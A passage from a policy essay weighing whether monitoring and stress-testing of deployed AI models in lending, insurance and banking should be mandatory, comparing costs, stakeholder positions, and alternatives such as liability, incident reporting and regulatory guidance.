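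| Loans a year | Average saving a year | Cost a year | Time to collect 600 outcomes, after the first year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 at most | $50,000 | 6 years |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 7 months |
| 5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 6 weeks |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 11 days |

The smallest lender would pay the full cost and learn almost nothing, because its model might well be retired before 600 loans were complete. Small lenders with the same supplier could pool their outcomes, and the supplier could run one test for all of them. A standard could require the supplier to do this and require small lenders only to send their data.

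Many firms would find even a modest programme expensive. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations and found that 53% of the financial firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI in total. A $50,000 programme would equal more than half of what such a firm spends on AI in a year.

The table counts only the lender's own savings. If monitoring saves a large bank four times what it costs, the bank should do it without being required to. A requirement adds something only where managers misjudge their own interest or where other people bear the harm. The fourth premise therefore depends mostly on the value of preventing harm such as unjustified refusals and misdirected payments, and no official figure includes that value.

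### Who wants a requirement

People who disagree about a requirement often disagree about different premises of the argument for it. Dolin and colleagues want statistically valid monitoring to become standard for predictive models in medicine, and they mainly defend the first premise. They argue that patients may already have suffered serious harm by the time clinicians notice a decline in a model's performance. They say less about cost.

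*Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an American Heart Association advisory by Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), found that hospitals vary considerably in how they monitor AI after release. It takes a middle position, with checks in proportion to risk. A hospital would not have to test its appointment software as thoroughly as a model that detects strokes, but someone would have to rank the risks.

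The EU's legislators kept the duty to monitor but made the template for the plan voluntary, so the argument for a requirement depends most on its fourth premise. The Commission had argued for "more flexibility" after consultations in which companies and others broadly asked for simpler rules. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions urged the EU not to weaken its digital protections, but their letter was about the wider digital package, and the issue of monitoring plans was not central to it.

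American insurance trade groups have heavily criticised a more practical proposal, a common tool for evaluating insurers' AI that state regulators planned to try out in 2026 (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reports that regulators were also divided over a model law on AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* quotes one argument for going further: a model that no longer fits its task can harm consumers, so insurers should have to explain how they test for drift.

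Industry wants some direction from regulators. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of financial firms and 67% of AI suppliers ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority, as did 79% of regulators. Both supporters and opponents of a requirement can cite these figures, because clearer guidance could mean either a binding standard or non-binding advice.

### Liability, incident reporting and guidance

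A government could instead rely on *liability*, making organisations pay for the harm they cause and letting them decide how to prevent it. The bank could then choose the cheapest effective method, and no standard would have to predict which one that will be. Liability works best when victims know what happened. A customer whose money went to a stranger will notice and complain, but an applicant whom the model wrongly refused will rarely find out. If only one victim in ten claims, the bank pays for a tenth of the harm and has too little reason to prevent the rest.

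New EU rules on product liability apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so they would not help the refused applicant. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Financial firms and their regulators disagree about who should be responsible for AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility on the financial firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers did. Liability can also discourage monitoring, because claimants can use a record of ignored alarms as evidence in court.

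Incident reporting costs less than monitoring and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that public databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. Rao and colleagues add that each database uses its own criteria and that no central body collects reports. These databases may miss a thousand unjustified refusals by a chatbot, even though they would probably include a single dramatic error.

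Regulators can also publish advice. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervision and from programmes in which firms test their AI. It can revise this advice far faster than a committee can revise a standard. Three months earlier, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) had reported that the FCA wanted tougher rules as agents spread through banking, so the regulator may not think advice is enough. Advice is most useful to firms that want to monitor but don't know how, and the NIST workshops suggest that there are many of these. It does little to change the behaviour of firms that would rather not know about problems with their AI.

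| Approach | When it acts | Agent pays the wrong person | Model wrongly refuses credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required monitoring and stress tests | Before harm, or while it continues | Can find the fault early | Helps only if the bank must look for such refusals |
| Liability | After harm | The customer can show the loss | The applicant rarely knows |
| Incident reporting | After somebody notices | Complaints reveal it | Few people would know to report it |
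| Voluntary guidance | Before harm, at firms that follow it | The bank has its own reasons to follow it | The bank has little reason to follow it |

A government can combine these approaches, and two of them, liability and incident reporting, work better if the bank has to keep good logs. A customer who sues needs the agent's trace to show what went wrong, and an incident report is more useful if investigators can count how many other conversations had the same fault. A duty to keep good logs would cost less than a full programme of monitoring and stress tests, and it would help with both even if the bank never looked at the logs itself.
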